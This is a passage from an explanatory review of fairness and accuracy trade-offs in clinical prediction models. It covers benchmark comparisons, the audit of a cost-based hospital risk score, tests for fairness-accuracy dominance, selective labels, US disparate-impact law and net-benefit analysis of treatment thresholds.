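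A win here is also much weaker than dominance, because Dang and colleagues reduced both axes to one number. With B for balanced accuracy and F for one minus the gap, the score is

1.25 × B × F / (0.25 × B + F)

If one method has a balanced accuracy of 72% and a gap of 0.10, and another has 70% and no gap, neither dominates the other. The first wins on the study's weighted score, 0.750 to 0.745, but the second would win with equal weights (2BF/(B + F)), 0.824 to 0.800. Under the study's weighting, a point of balanced accuracy near these values counts about six times as much as a point of the gap. The researchers chose this weighting because they thought that losing detections for the sake of fairness would be hard to justify in health care. That view is defensible, but a hospital with a different view could get a different list of winners. The 32 scenarios also reuse the same people many times,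 so 18 wins to 12 is not strong evidence that one method is better in general.

Closing a gap for one attribute often widened the gap for another. This happened most with leaving out the protected attribute and less with the two post-processing methods. A hospital that compares methods only on race could therefore choose one that widens gaps by sex or income, and the plot would not show this.

### A curve against a cluster of points

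The evolved weights of Saini and colleagues, which did so well on hypervolume with accuracy and demographic parity, had a less impressive record with other axes. Out of 11 datasets, the results were:

| Accuracy axis | Fairness axis | Datasets on which evolved weights beat both rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Demographic parity | 10 |
| AUROC | Demographic parity | 7 |
| AUROC | Missed cases | 5 |
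| Accuracy | Missed cases | 2 |

The missed-case measure compares each group's share of missed cases with the overall share, weighted by how common the outcome is in that group. Clinicians would be more likely to care about this measure than about demographic parity, but a statistical model of all the results confirmed that evolved weights helped significantly less with it.

When the measures were accuracy and missed cases, evolved weights won only on the two postpartum depression datasets, but they did not beat both rivals on either one when AUROC replaced accuracy. This may be because the researchers trained on samples from which they had removed many women without depression, then tested on the natural mix. A model trained that way tends to flag too many people. A search over weights can correct this by giving more weight to women without depression, which improves accuracy but may barely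 change the ranking of patients, and therefore the AUROC.

More generally, the comparison favors the genetic algorithm. It tried 1,000 different sets of weights, each a different compromise between accuracy and fairness, so its points can spread along a curve. The other two methods also got 1,000 attempts each, but every attempt used the same weights with a new random seed, so their points cluster around one compromise. Spread tends to increase hypervolume, which gives the genetic algorithm an advantage even if its individual models are no better. Post-processing the equally weighted model at several levels of slack would have given that method a curve too.

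The researchers also built every frontier from test results, which favours a method with more varied candidates.

### When accuracy hides missed deaths

The clearest reversal comes from an intensive care study, *Beyond Demographic Balance* (Noman, Hashem and colleagues, 2026). It trained a neural network on 17,883 stays at the Boston hospital and tested several adjustments to it on another 4,400 stays, in which 494 patients died. Reweighing scored very well on accuracy and AUROC, and its false positive rate was close to zero in every group. But its median true positive rate was about 0.15 to 0.45 across ethnic groups, compared with roughly 0.70 to 0.96 for the other methods.

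Round numbers in that range show how this can happen. Suppose the reweighed model catches 30% of the deaths and raises false alarms for 1% of survivors, while the ordinary model catches 80% and raises false alarms for 25%. The reweighed model then finds 148 deaths with 39 false alarms, for an accuracy of 91%, and the ordinary model finds 395 deaths with 977 false alarms, for an accuracy of 76%. A model that never predicted death would be 89% accurate, so the reweighed model gets most of its accuracy from rarely predicting death.

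As with postpartum depression, a good AUROC combined with poor sensitivity points to an unsuitable threshold. All the methods used a threshold of 50%, although only 11% of patients died. One of the comparators, temperature scaling, makes scores more or less extreme without moving any of them across 50%, so it could not have changed which patients were flagged. Because the comparison tests the models only at 50%, it can't show which would be best if a hospital chose a more suitable threshold.

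The researchers' own method retrains only the last layers of the network, using a sample with equal numbers from every combination of ethnicity, sex and insurance. Among Medicare patients, it lowered the median false positive rate from about 0.31 to 0.23 and kept the true positive rate at around 0.8 or higher. This looks like a useful improvement, though a shift in the scores could again explain part of it.

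Noman and colleagues also argue that results by ethnicity alone hide differences within ethnic groups. In their most striking example, the network correctly predicted 94% of deaths among Black women with Medicare but 40% among Black women in the "other" insurance category. This is weak evidence because the second figure is two deaths out of five. The evidence is better for white patients. True positive rates across four large subgroups ranged from 68% to 78%, a difference with a standard error of about eight points. False positive rates ranged from 15% to 23%, and that difference is unlikely to be chance because each subgroup had 500 or more survivors. Finer groups can reveal real differences only when they contain enough patients, and the median subgroup in this study had five deaths.

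The choice of accuracy measure can also change how many settings lie on a frontier, as it did for the risk-score model on FLCHAIN. The C-index measures how well a model ranks people by risk, and the integrated Brier score measures how far predicted survival probabilities are from the actual outcomes. *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* reports how many settings lie on the frontier for five other combinations of dataset and model.

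| Dataset | Model predicts | On the frontier by C-index | By Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLCHAIN (deaths) | Survival curve | 6 of 11 | 1 of 11 |
| WHAS (deaths) | Risk score | 5 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| WHAS (deaths) | Survival curve | 6 of 11 | 2 of 11 |
| ROSSI (rearrests) | Risk score | 2 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| ROSSI (rearrests) | Survival curve | 1 of 11 | 6 of 11 |

On FLCHAIN, the setting with the strongest penalty is the only one left on the frontier when accuracy is measured by the Brier score. It was both the most accurate and the fairest, so a hospital would face no trade-off. Measured by the C-index, the same penalty made the model somewhat worse at ranking patients, and the hospital would have to choose among six settings. The pattern is reversed on ROSSI. ROSSI and WHAS each have fewer than 500 records, so the membership of their frontiers is probably unstable, but FLCHAIN has 7,874.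 These comparisons are all between settings of one method, but whether one method dominates another could also depend on the accuracy measure.

### Whether more data moves the frontier

All these methods work with a fixed set of patient records. Adding records from more patients does not change the theoretical limit, but it can bring a trained model closer to that limit and so improve every point on the frontier that the hospital can reach in practice.

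Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, tested the most practical version of this idea, which is to add records from other hospitals. They used data from 12 US hospitals with more than 2,000 intensive care patients each. For each hospital, they trained a model on 1,000 of its own patients, added 1,000 from one of the other hospitals, and measured the change in accuracy for each ethnic group. At one hospital, every outside source raised accuracy overall and for white and Black patients, but nearly every source lowered it for patients in the "other" category. Adding 1,000 more of a hospital's own patients generally helped, but at least one outside source typically helped more.

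They then tested three sensible rules for choosing a source, and none predicted which sources would help. The rules were to choose the source with the largest share of the group you want to help, the one with the most patients from that group, or the one whose patients most resemble your own.

The mean discrepancy is the difference between the share of a group that the model flags and the share that has the outcome. If 12% of a group have the outcome and the model flags 4%, at least 8% of its predictions for that group must be wrong, so a large discrepancy limits accuracy. A small discrepancy doesn't guarantee high accuracy, because the model may flag the wrong people. Data sources that reduced the discrepancy tended to raise accuracy, most clearly for minority groups. This is of limited use for choosing data, because a hospital can calculate the new discrepancy only by training a model with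 each candidate source and testing it on patients with known outcomes, and by then it could simply compare the accuracies.

Tan and colleagues also recalibrated the models after adding data, and conclude that combining the two steps gives the best results, including better worst cases. Their averages support this only in part:

| Change in accuracy | Black patients | Other patients | White patients |
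|---|---|---|---|
| Best source | +4.2 | +6.1 | +2.3 |
| Best source, recalibrated | +3.4 | +8.7 | +2.8 |
| Worst source | −4.1 | −3.4 | −3.4 |
| Worst source, recalibrated | −5.9 | −13.0 | +1.2 |

With the worst source, recalibration helped white patients and hurt the other two groups. Recalibration used 200 patients drawn from the same mixture of hospitals as the training data, so it may have tuned the scores to the wrong population. A small group would also have had little influence on the recalibration.

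Many of the changes for small groups could be noise. The hospital where "other" patients fared badly had 132 of them among 2,456 patients, or about 21 in a test set of 400, so one patient moves the group's accuracy by nearly five points. Averaging over five splits of the data reduces this noise somewhat. In a second experiment, on admissions to the Boston hospital, adding emergency patients to a model for urgent admissions lowered accuracy for Black patients by 4.2 points, but the urgent category contained only 17 Black patients, so the change amounts to less than one person. The study is good evidence that adding data doesn't automatically help every group, but much weaker evidence about which groups it harms.

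Adding information about each patient can move the fairness-accuracy frontier itself. Dang and colleagues found weak evidence of this in their depression data. The difference in true positive rate between women and men was 41 percentage points in the cohort of 911 young people, where the model had 23 inputs, 17 points in the US survey, with 86 inputs, and 11 points in UK Biobank, with 143. They credit the larger samples and richer inputs, but the comparison can't separate these from other differences between a study of maltreated children and one of middle-aged volunteers.

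### How rarely anyone reports a comparison

Developers of prominent clinical models seldom reach the point of choosing between fairness methods. Rountree and colleagues found no fairness metric in any of 45 highly cited papers. They had expected better of the 22 on COVID-19, since fairness metrics were well established before the pandemic. Some developers compared AUROCs between sexes or races, but they rarely discussed what a difference would mean for fairness.

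Part of the reason is that many datasets draw mostly on one racial or ethnic group. Among papers that recorded race or ethnicity, 13 of 14 on cardiovascular disease and 5 of 10 on COVID-19 drew more than half of their participants from a single group. One cardiovascular model used more than nine million British patient records, over 85% of them from patients who were white or had no recorded ethnicity. A developer with few patients outside the majority group can calculate a fairness gap but will struggle to tell whether it is real. Rountree and colleagues also blame a lack of clear advice about which metric to use.

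Researchers who try to reduce bias usually report success. *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* (Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 35 clinical studies published up to November 2022. It found that 85% reported an effective reduction in bias, 8% reported that a strategy was ineffective, and 5% reported no effect. That is a far better record than in Chen and colleagues' controlled tests, where a quarter of the results were lose-lose.

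The two figures measure different things. A study can truthfully report less bias when a method narrowed a gap but also lost accuracy, as happened with some versions of the postpartum depression model, which became worse at detecting cases. Researchers are also more likely to write up a method that worked. In addition, most of the reviewed studies did not use the methods that the benchmarks mainly test. In 21 of the 35, the researchers changed the design of the model, for example by adding or removing race as an input, fitting separate models for each group or predicting a different outcome. Seven studies recalibrated the scores afterwards. The review's list of techniques does not include separate decision thresholds for each group, which theory and the largest benchmark both support.

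All 35 studies worked from past records, and Gadhoumi and colleagues found none that had tested its method in a real clinical setting.

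## The audit of a deployed hospital algorithm

Few fairness methods have reached the clinic, but hospitals have used risk scores for years. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a commercial score that hospitals across the United States were using to choose patients for care management programmes. These programmes give people with complex illnesses extra nursing help and primary care appointments. Outside researchers rarely see more than such a product's output, but this team had its inputs, its predictions, the outcome it was trained to predict and what later happened to the patients.

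The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were in the top 3%. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who decided whether the patients would benefit from the programme. The score did not use race.

### Why predicting cost misled

At the cut-off for the top 3% of scores, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. In effect, a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. Illness counts depend on what doctors have diagnosed, so the researchers also compared test results. At the same score, Black patients had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia.

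Yet the score was well calibrated for the outcome it predicted, the patient's total medical costs over the year. In the top 5% of scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. An auditor who compared predicted with actual costs would have found almost nothing wrong.

The bias arose because Black patients cost less than equally sick White patients. They cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, and $1,144 less than those with the same specific illnesses. They had less inpatient surgery and specialist care, but more emergency care and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of insurance cannot explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest possible causes including transport, work and childcare, mistrust of the health system and differences in how doctors treat Black patients, but their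 data cannot separate these. Whatever the cause, predicting cost more accurately would not have removed the bias.

To estimate its size, they simulated a programme that replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The Black share of the top 3% rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. These are the study's best-known figures, but no real score could achieve 46.5%. The simulation used the illnesses that patients turned out to have, which nobody knows when calculating a score. It also never brought in sick White patients from below the cut-off.

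### Changing the outcome label

Three models that the researchers trained themselves are a better guide to what a hospital could achieve. All three used the same inputs, again without race, and differed only in the outcome label. The table shows how much of each outcome occurred among the 3% of patients with the highest scores. Avoidable costs are those of emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Model trained to predict | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic illnesses | Black patients in the top 3% |
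|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Obermeyer and colleagues describe the models' predictive performance as similar, which slightly understates the difference. The illness model captures 41% more chronic illness than the total-cost model but 27% less cost, so which model is more accurate depends on whether accuracy is measured by illness or by cost.

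The choice of fairness measure matters just as much. Black patients made up about 12% of the sample, so the total-cost model selects about 3.6% of Black patients and 2.9% of White patients. The illness model selects about 6.7% of Black patients and 2.5% of White patients. The total-cost model would therefore look much fairer on a plot of demographic parity, even though it is the model that overlooks sick Black patients. Black patients in this hospital needed more care, averaging 1.9 active chronic illnesses against 1.2 for White patients.

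The manufacturer repeated the audit on 3.7 million patients in its own national data and confirmed the bias. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses in total than White patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the manufacturer replaced the cost label with an index that combined predictions of health and cost, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758. They kept the same patients, inputs and training process. The fairness methods in the earlier benchmarks would not have replaced this change, because they take the label as given.

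Doctors' judgement did little to correct the score. Only 1.3% of the observations were of patients enrolled in the programme, and 19.2% of these were of Black patients. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and by the researchers' own test the difference could easily be due to chance. Enrolling the same number of patients with the worst predicted health would have given 29.2% and covered 7.6% of all active chronic illnesses, compared with 3.3% for the patients actually enrolled.

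### Testing whether the algorithm was dominated

Auerbach and colleagues applied their test for FA-dominance to this case, using data on 48,784 patients. They tested whether some alternative FA-dominates the existing algorithm, which here means that it is more accurate for each group and has a smaller accuracy gap between them. They measured each group's accuracy as the average number of active chronic illnesses among the patients the algorithm would enrol, and the fairness gap as the difference between the two averages.

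To find alternatives, they trained random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, to predict chronic illness. Each alternative had to keep to the hospital's limit by enrolling only the top 3%. These were the results on the first random split of the data:

| Average chronic illnesses among those enrolled | Hospital's algorithm | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Black patients | 6.33 | 7.44 |
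| White patients | 5.14 | 7.35 |
| Gap | 1.19 | 0.09 |

The alternative is better on all three measures. Over repeated splits, the median p-value was 0.0001, far below the test's threshold of 0.025, so the improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Auerbach and colleagues also tested how large an improvement the data could support. They found that an alternative could reduce the gap by up to 64% with no loss of accuracy for either group, or raise accuracy by up to 9% with no loss of fairness. Both figures are well below the estimates from the first split, where the gap fell by 92% and accuracy rose by 18% for Black patients and 43% for White patients. The improvement a test can confirm may be much smaller than the estimate. If half of the patients are in the test set, only about 730 of them are in the top 3%, and perhaps 130 of those are Black.

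By this accuracy measure, the hospital's algorithm was more accurate for Black patients than for White patients, because Black patients had to be sicker for the algorithm to select them. A hospital that looked only at accuracy by group might wrongly conclude that the algorithm served White patients badly.

The measure also doesn't account for how many patients from each group are enrolled. Suppose a programme has 100 places and gives 18 to Black patients, who average 6.3 illnesses, and 82 to White patients, who average 5.1. A new algorithm enrols only the eight sickest Black patients, who average 7.4, and gives the other ten places to very sick White patients. It also replaces some of the healthier White patients with sicker ones, which raises the White average to 6.5. The new algorithm FA-dominates the old one because accuracy is higher in both groups and the gap is smaller, yet ten fewer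 Black patients get help. This probably didn't happen in the real case, since the illness model in the earlier experiment selected more Black patients than the cost models did. Still, anyone using the test should also report the number enrolled from each group.

### What the result proves

The result shows that the hospital could have chosen sicker patients of both races while treating the races more equally. It does not show that the manufacturer built a poor model. The random forests were trained to predict the same outcome that Auerbach and colleagues used to judge them, while the commercial algorithm was trained to predict cost, so the forests should find more illness. The test therefore mostly measures the effect of choosing the wrong label, which is a real fault but a different one from being inefficient at predicting cost.

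The alternatives may also have benefited from training on patients from the same hospital, whereas the commercial model was trained on national data. Obermeyer and colleagues' three models help separate these explanations because all of them were trained on the hospital's own patients. The local model trained on total costs selected an even smaller share of Black patients than the commercial score did (14.1% against 17.7%), so local training alone would not have helped. Changing the local model's label to chronic illness nearly doubled its share.

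Another limitation is that the test probably used synthetic patient records. Obermeyer and colleagues could not release the hospital's records, so they published a synthetic dataset that imitates them, and the 48,784 patients appear to come from it. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (2023) explains that the software that generated this dataset preserves the averages and covariances of the original. It may not preserve the more complicated patterns that a random forest can use. A p-value of 0.0001 is therefore strong evidence about the synthetic population, but weaker evidence about the hospital's patients.

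In the experiments on real records, changing the label from total costs to chronic illnesses raised the number of illnesses among the top 3% by 41%, close to the 43% gain for White patients in the synthetic data. The starting points differ, so this is only a rough check, but it makes the main finding credible, because an improvement of this size is unlikely to be an artefact of the synthetic data.

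### If the hospital cares about cost

A hospital could reply that the programme exists partly to save money, so accuracy should mean finding expensive patients. Auerbach and colleagues rerun their test in an appendix with accuracy redefined as cost. Their summary states the null hypothesis backwards, but as in the main test, a rejection is evidence that the algorithm can be improved, here by an alternative that does at least as well on cost and better on fairness.

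The three label experiments suggest that the answer depends on which costs the hospital has in mind. If it wants to find the patients with the highest total costs, the illness model is a poor replacement for a cost model trained on the same data. The 3% of patients it ranks highest account for 12.1% of costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model. But according to Obermeyer and colleagues, care management programmes mainly prevent sudden deteriorations that put people in hospital, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. A hospital that wants to save money should therefore look for patients with high avoidable costs.

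On that measure, the model trained on avoidable costs beats the one trained on total costs, by 21.5% to 18.7%. It also selects about 50% more Black patients and finds more chronic illness. This is a stronger argument against the total-cost label than the comparison with the illness model, because it holds even if we accept the hospital's financial aim. But the programme would not necessarily reduce costs for the patients whose avoidable costs are high.

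Requiring no loss of accuracy on *total* cost also creates a fairness problem. The hospital had spent little on Black patients relative to how sick they were, so an alternative algorithm that found more sick Black patients could fail the requirement just because of that low spending.

### Outcomes that nobody recorded

Chronic illness is a better label than cost, but hospital records include an illness only if someone has diagnosed it, so patients who rarely see a doctor can look healthy. Care can also change the label. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* reanalysed the synthetic data and found that cost, used as a proxy for illness, had very different error rates for patients inside and outside the programme. One likely reason is that closer supervision leads to more treatment, and so to higher costs for the same illnesses.

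The problem is worse when outcomes are known only for patients whom doctors chose to test or treat. Economists call this the selective labels problem. If doctors order a scan only for patients who seem likely to have a tumour, the hospital has no results for the rest. Measuring a model's accuracy on scanned patients alone could make the model look much better or worse than it is.

Liu, Molinari and Velez work out what the hospital can still conclude in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026). They begin by assuming nothing about why some outcomes are missing. For this case, they measure accuracy by the share of wrong decisions and fairness by demographic parity, which compares how often the algorithm flags patients in each group. Flagging rates don't depend on patients' outcomes, so only the share of wrong decisions is uncertain.

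Suppose that each of two groups contains 100 patients with severe symptoms, whom the current algorithm does not flag, and 100 with mild symptoms, whom it does. The hospital has tested most of them:

| Patients in each group | Tested | Sick among those tested | Possible number sick | Current errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with severe symptoms, not flagged | 90 | 80 | 80 to 90 | 80 to 90 missed cases |
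| 100 with mild symptoms, flagged | 80 | 10 | 10 to 30 | 70 to 90 false alarms |

The algorithm makes between 150 and 180 errors in each group. If the hospital flagged the patients with severe symptoms instead, it would make between 20 and 50. It would still flag 100 patients in each group, so the demographic parity gap would not change. The new rule would therefore make fewer errors in both groups, whatever the true conditions of the untested patients.

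Now suppose the hospital has tested only 30 patients of each kind, and found 25 sick patients among those with severe symptoms and five among those with mild symptoms. The total number of sick patients, including those not tested, could be anywhere from 25 to 95 in the severe group and from 5 to 75 in the mild group. If the totals were 40 and 60, the current decisions would be the best possible. That seems unlikely, but the recorded outcomes can't rule it out, so the hospital can't prove that the algorithm is dominated without assuming something about the untested patients.

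The same uncertainty affects the frontier, because the errors of every possible alternative also depend on the missing outcomes. A hospital has to make the same assumption about how many untested patients are sick when it judges the current algorithm and when it judges an alternative. Liu and colleagues therefore check whether any one set of missing outcomes would put the algorithm on the frontier. If none would, they construct a single alternative that lowers both groups' errors without widening the gap, whatever the missing outcomes are. The swap in the first example is one such alternative.

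These bounds would not have settled the commercial algorithm's case. They use demographic parity, and by that measure the total-cost model looked fairest. They also require the hospital to know whose outcomes are missing, but a patient with no recorded diagnosis may be healthy or ill but undiagnosed. The hospital did avoid the most severe form of this problem, because it also recorded illnesses and costs for patients outside the programme.

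The frontier becomes a single curve again if outcomes are missing at random, meaning that among patients with the same recorded data, doctors' choice of whom to test is unrelated to who is sick. The hospital can then weight each tested patient more heavily to represent similar untested patients. If doctors tested 30 of 100 similar patients, each tested patient counts as 3.3 patients, and in the second example the hospital would estimate that 83 of the 100 patients with severe symptoms are sick. This version works for any measure of loss and allows different measures for accuracy and fairness, which Liu and Molinari's earlier method did not.

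Missing at random is a strong assumption in a hospital. Doctors often order a test because a patient looks unwell, and the record may not show this. The method also fails for any type of patient whom doctors never test. Liu and colleagues are still developing the software and the first applications to real data, so it is not yet known how wide the bounds would be for a typical clinical model.

### The search for a less discriminatory alternative

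US law distinguishes between disparate treatment, which means deliberately treating people differently because of their race or another protected characteristic, and disparate impact, which means disproportionately harming one group regardless of intent. The commercial algorithm is a natural example of disparate impact, since it excluded race and its developers need not have intended the result.

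Liu and Molinari describe how a disparate-impact case works in employment. A job applicant first shows that a selection procedure harms one group more than another. The employer can defend the procedure as a business necessity. The applicant can then challenge that justification, or show that another procedure would meet the employer's need with less harm to the group. Lawyers call such a procedure a less discriminatory alternative.

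The test by Auerbach and colleagues fits this last step well because it puts the burden of proof on the challenger. An alternative that FA-dominates the existing algorithm meets the need at least as well and narrows the gap. But someone has to define the need before running the test. If a court accepted that a hospital needs to predict total costs, the comparison based on chronic illness would be irrelevant. And if the challenger fails the test, that doesn't prove the existing algorithm is necessary.

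Post-processing with a separate threshold for each racial group did best in the benchmarks, but it treats patients differently by race and so could invite a legal claim of disparate treatment. Changing the outcome label avoids this. Obermeyer and colleagues left race out of all three of their models, and the two with better labels still selected many more Black patients than the model trained on total costs.

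In health care, the federal basis for such a challenge has recently become much weaker. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits racial discrimination in programmes that receive federal money, which includes most hospitals. Regulations issued by the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had long extended this prohibition to disparate impact. The Supreme Court ruled in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private individuals could not sue under such regulations, so enforcement depended largely on HHS. *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination*, an October 2026 brief from the health policy research organisation KFF, reports that a final rule issued that year stops HHS from using disparate impact to establish discrimination under Title VI.

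Under that rule, HHS could not find a violation of Title VI from an audit like this one alone, however small the p-value. It would need evidence of intent, and a developer's choice of a standard industry label is weak evidence of that. The rule leaves in place the disparate-impact standard in employment law, which Congress wrote into statute in 1991. A patient or regulator might still be able to challenge a clinical algorithm under state law or the separate anti-discrimination section of the Affordable Care Act, depending on how those laws are worded and enforced.

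Hospitals can use the same test without a legal dispute, for example when deciding whether to renew a contract for a risk score. They would need the vendor's scores, the patients' later outcomes and their race, all of which Obermeyer and colleagues obtained from one hospital. The manufacturer of the score they studied began working on a better label after the researchers contacted it with their results, before publication.

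## Decision analysis: when the two axes miss what happens to patients

Predicting illness instead of cost gave the hospital a better list of patients, but it still had to decide how much each kind of mistake matters. A child whose infection is missed may return to hospital much sicker, while a false alarm may lead to one unnecessary urine test. Both mistakes have equal weight in accuracy, and false alarms don't affect the gap in true positive rates. Decision analysts first consider the consequences for patients, then choose a measure that reflects them.

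### Deriving net benefit

Let a, b, c and d be the value to a patient of a true positive, a false positive, a false negative and a true negative. For a patient with risk p, treatment is worth pa + (1 − p)b on average, and no treatment is worth pc + (1 − p)d. Treatment is the better choice when

p(a − c) > (1 − p)(d − b)

Here a − c is the benefit of treating someone who is sick, and d − b is the harm of treating someone who is not. The threshold t is the risk at which the two sides are equal, so

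(d − b)/(a − c) = t/(1 − t)

Compared with treating nobody, each true positive gains a − c and each false positive loses d − b. Adding these up over n patients, dividing by n, and taking one true positive as the unit gives

Net benefit = TP/n − FP/n × t/(1 − t)

The weight of a false alarm is therefore 1/9 at a 10% threshold and 1 at 50%. If a hospital is unsure of its threshold, it can draw a decision curve, which plots net benefit against t. These plots commonly include lines for treating everyone and treating nobody (*Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, 2025).

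Here is each classifier's net benefit in the invented hospital, in true positives per 1,000 patients. Each classifier makes the same decisions in both columns, and only the weight of a false alarm changes.

| Classifier | True positives | False positives | Net benefit at 10% | Net benefit at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 110 | 105 | 98.3 | 5 |
| Q | 117 | 150 | 100.3 | −33 |
| R | 118 | 128 | 103.8 | −10 |
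| Flag everyone | 150 | 850 | 55.6 | −700 |
| Flag nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a threshold of 50%, the ranking is the same as for accuracy, because net benefit then equals accuracy minus the share of healthy patients (85%). At 10%, R comes first, P falls behind Q, and flagging nobody comes last. R finds eight more cases than P and raises 23 more false alarms, so it has the higher net benefit at any threshold below 8/31, or about 26%. R beats Q at every threshold because it finds more cases with fewer false alarms.

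Neither P nor R dominates the other on a plot of accuracy against the gap. If the hospital uses a 10% threshold and plots net benefit instead of accuracy, R dominates P.

### Equal treatment at equal risk

The derivation does not use the patient's group. If treatment has the same benefits and harms for everyone and the score is calibrated in each group, the same threshold is best for all groups. Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*, argue that developers should therefore aim for good, calibrated predictions in every group rather than equal error rates.

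Separate thresholds break this link. With thresholds of 67% and 33%, a patient with a 50% risk gets treatment in one group but not in the other, although both would gain the same from it. The loss can fall on the group that the thresholds were supposed to help. Take the earlier example of two groups of 1,000 patients, in which every patient has a risk of either 5% or 30%:

| Rule | Equal opportunity gap | Net benefit at 10%, per 1,000 |
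|---|---|---|
| Flag everyone above 10% | 46 points | 67 |
| Also flag 76% of group B's low-risk patients | 0 | 48 |
| Flag only 47% of group A's high-risk patients | 0 | 37 |
| Flag nobody | 0 | 0 |

Of every 100 low-risk patients in group B whom the second rule flags, five are sick and 95 are not. At a 10% threshold, the harm from 95 false alarms equals the benefit of about 10.6 true positives. The extra flags yield only five, so they do more harm than good, and all of the net harm falls on group B.

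*Designing equitable algorithms* treats calibration as a fairness principle because it supports similar decisions for people with similar risks. Its example is diabetes screening, where risk differs between racial groups. Using a model that omits race and ethnicity would deny screening to nearly 14% of Asian patients who could expect to benefit from it, and would screen about 9% of white patients who could expect a net cost.

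The principle allows different thresholds when the treatment works less well in one group, or when patients in that group mind the side effects more. The hospital would need evidence of that difference, which a gap in error rates does not provide.

### Why calibrated scores have unequal error rates

Error rates can differ between two groups even when a disease is equally common in both. Suppose each group has 1,000 patients, and 10% of them are sick. In group A, half the patients have a 2% risk and half have an 18% risk. In group B, half have a 9% risk and half have an 11% risk. The score is perfectly calibrated, and the hospital flags everyone above 10%, which is half of each group. It catches 90 of the 100 cases in group A but only 55 of the 100 in group B.

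The groups differ only in how far their risks spread from the average. The available data separate the sick from the healthy much better in group A. Better data about group B would help its patients, whereas a lower threshold would only move the hospital to a different point on the same ROC curve.

The loss from closing the gap also depends on the spread. The hospital could match group A's true positive rate by flagging 389 of group B's patients who have a 9% risk. This would find 35 more cases and raise 354 more false alarms, a net loss equal to about four true positives, compared with 38 in the previous example, where the extra patients had a 5% risk. A hospital that values parity for other reasons might accept the smaller loss, since patients with a 9% risk are borderline cases.

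### Testing fairness methods on statin decisions

Pfohl and colleagues tested their argument on the insurance records of 5.8 million Americans aged 40 to 75. They predicted each person's risk of heart attack, stroke or fatal heart disease within ten years. Doctors use such predictions to decide who should take a statin to lower cholesterol, and US guidelines tie this decision to risk thresholds of 7.5% and 20%. Foryciarz, Pfohl and colleagues had pointed out in *Evaluating algorithmic fairness in the presence of clinical guidelines* (2021) that following such guidelines requires calibrated risk estimates.

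Pfohl and colleagues first estimated how much a statin lowers a patient's risk. Trials suggest that each reduction of 1 mmol/L in LDL cholesterol lowers risk by 22%. A moderate dose lowers LDL by 43%, and the average patient started at 3.01 mmol/L, so risk should fall by 27.5%. For a patient with a 7.5% risk, that is a reduction of about 2.1 percentage points. A doctor who sets the treatment threshold at 7.5% must therefore regard the drug's harms as equivalent to about 2.1 points of risk. This version of net benefit is the number of events prevented minus these harms, and it ranks models in the same order as the standard formula.

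They compared ordinary training with separate models for each group, penalties on differences in AUROC or loss, and distributionally robust optimisation. No alternative consistently gave more net benefit than ordinary training. Some methods helped some groups slightly, but only by improving calibration. When the researchers adjusted the thresholds to correct for miscalibration, no method beat ordinary training in any group.

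Next, they penalised violations of equalized odds with five different weights. The strongest penalties brought the groups' error rates close together but clearly lowered net benefit in every racial and ethnic group. Scores bunched around the average risk, so a score of 7.5% no longer meant a risk of 7.5%. Moving the thresholds to correct this recovered most of the lost benefit but also brought back the differences in error rates. Weak penalties did little harm and even improved calibration, because the ordinary model had overestimated risk.

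About 82% of patients in the study started a statin, died of other causes or left their insurer within ten years, so their untreated outcomes are unknown. The researchers gave more weight to similar patients who remained, which works only if the two sets of patients really were alike. They also assumed that the records captured heart disease equally well in every group and that statins were equally effective in each. They did not test post-processing with separate thresholds, although their theory implies that it would also lower net benefit.

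Even without a fairness penalty, the model with the smallest gap between groups can also have lower net benefit for some of them. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* compared models at a 5% threshold. A model that used race had the smallest difference in positive predictive value between groups, at 4.9 percentage points. It had higher net benefit than the model without race for Asian, Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients, but lower net benefit for White and Black patients.

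### Comparing benefit between groups

Net benefit can compare two models for the same patients, but it is a poor way to compare groups. If a hospital treats nobody, the net benefit is zero in every group, however many of its members are sick. Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, therefore add the disease burden that each group starts with:

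Subgroup net benefit = 1 − prevalence + λ × net benefit

In this formula, λ is the effectiveness of treatment, from 0 if it is useless to 1 if it restores full health. (It has nothing to do with the penalty weight λ.) A group scores 1 if nobody has the disease and 0 if everybody has it and goes untreated. With a 10% threshold and a treatment that is half effective, the invented hospital's groups score as follows:

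| | Group A | Group B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0.800 | 0.900 | 0.100 |
| Classifier P | 0.873 | 0.925 | 0.052 |
| Classifier R | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.058 |

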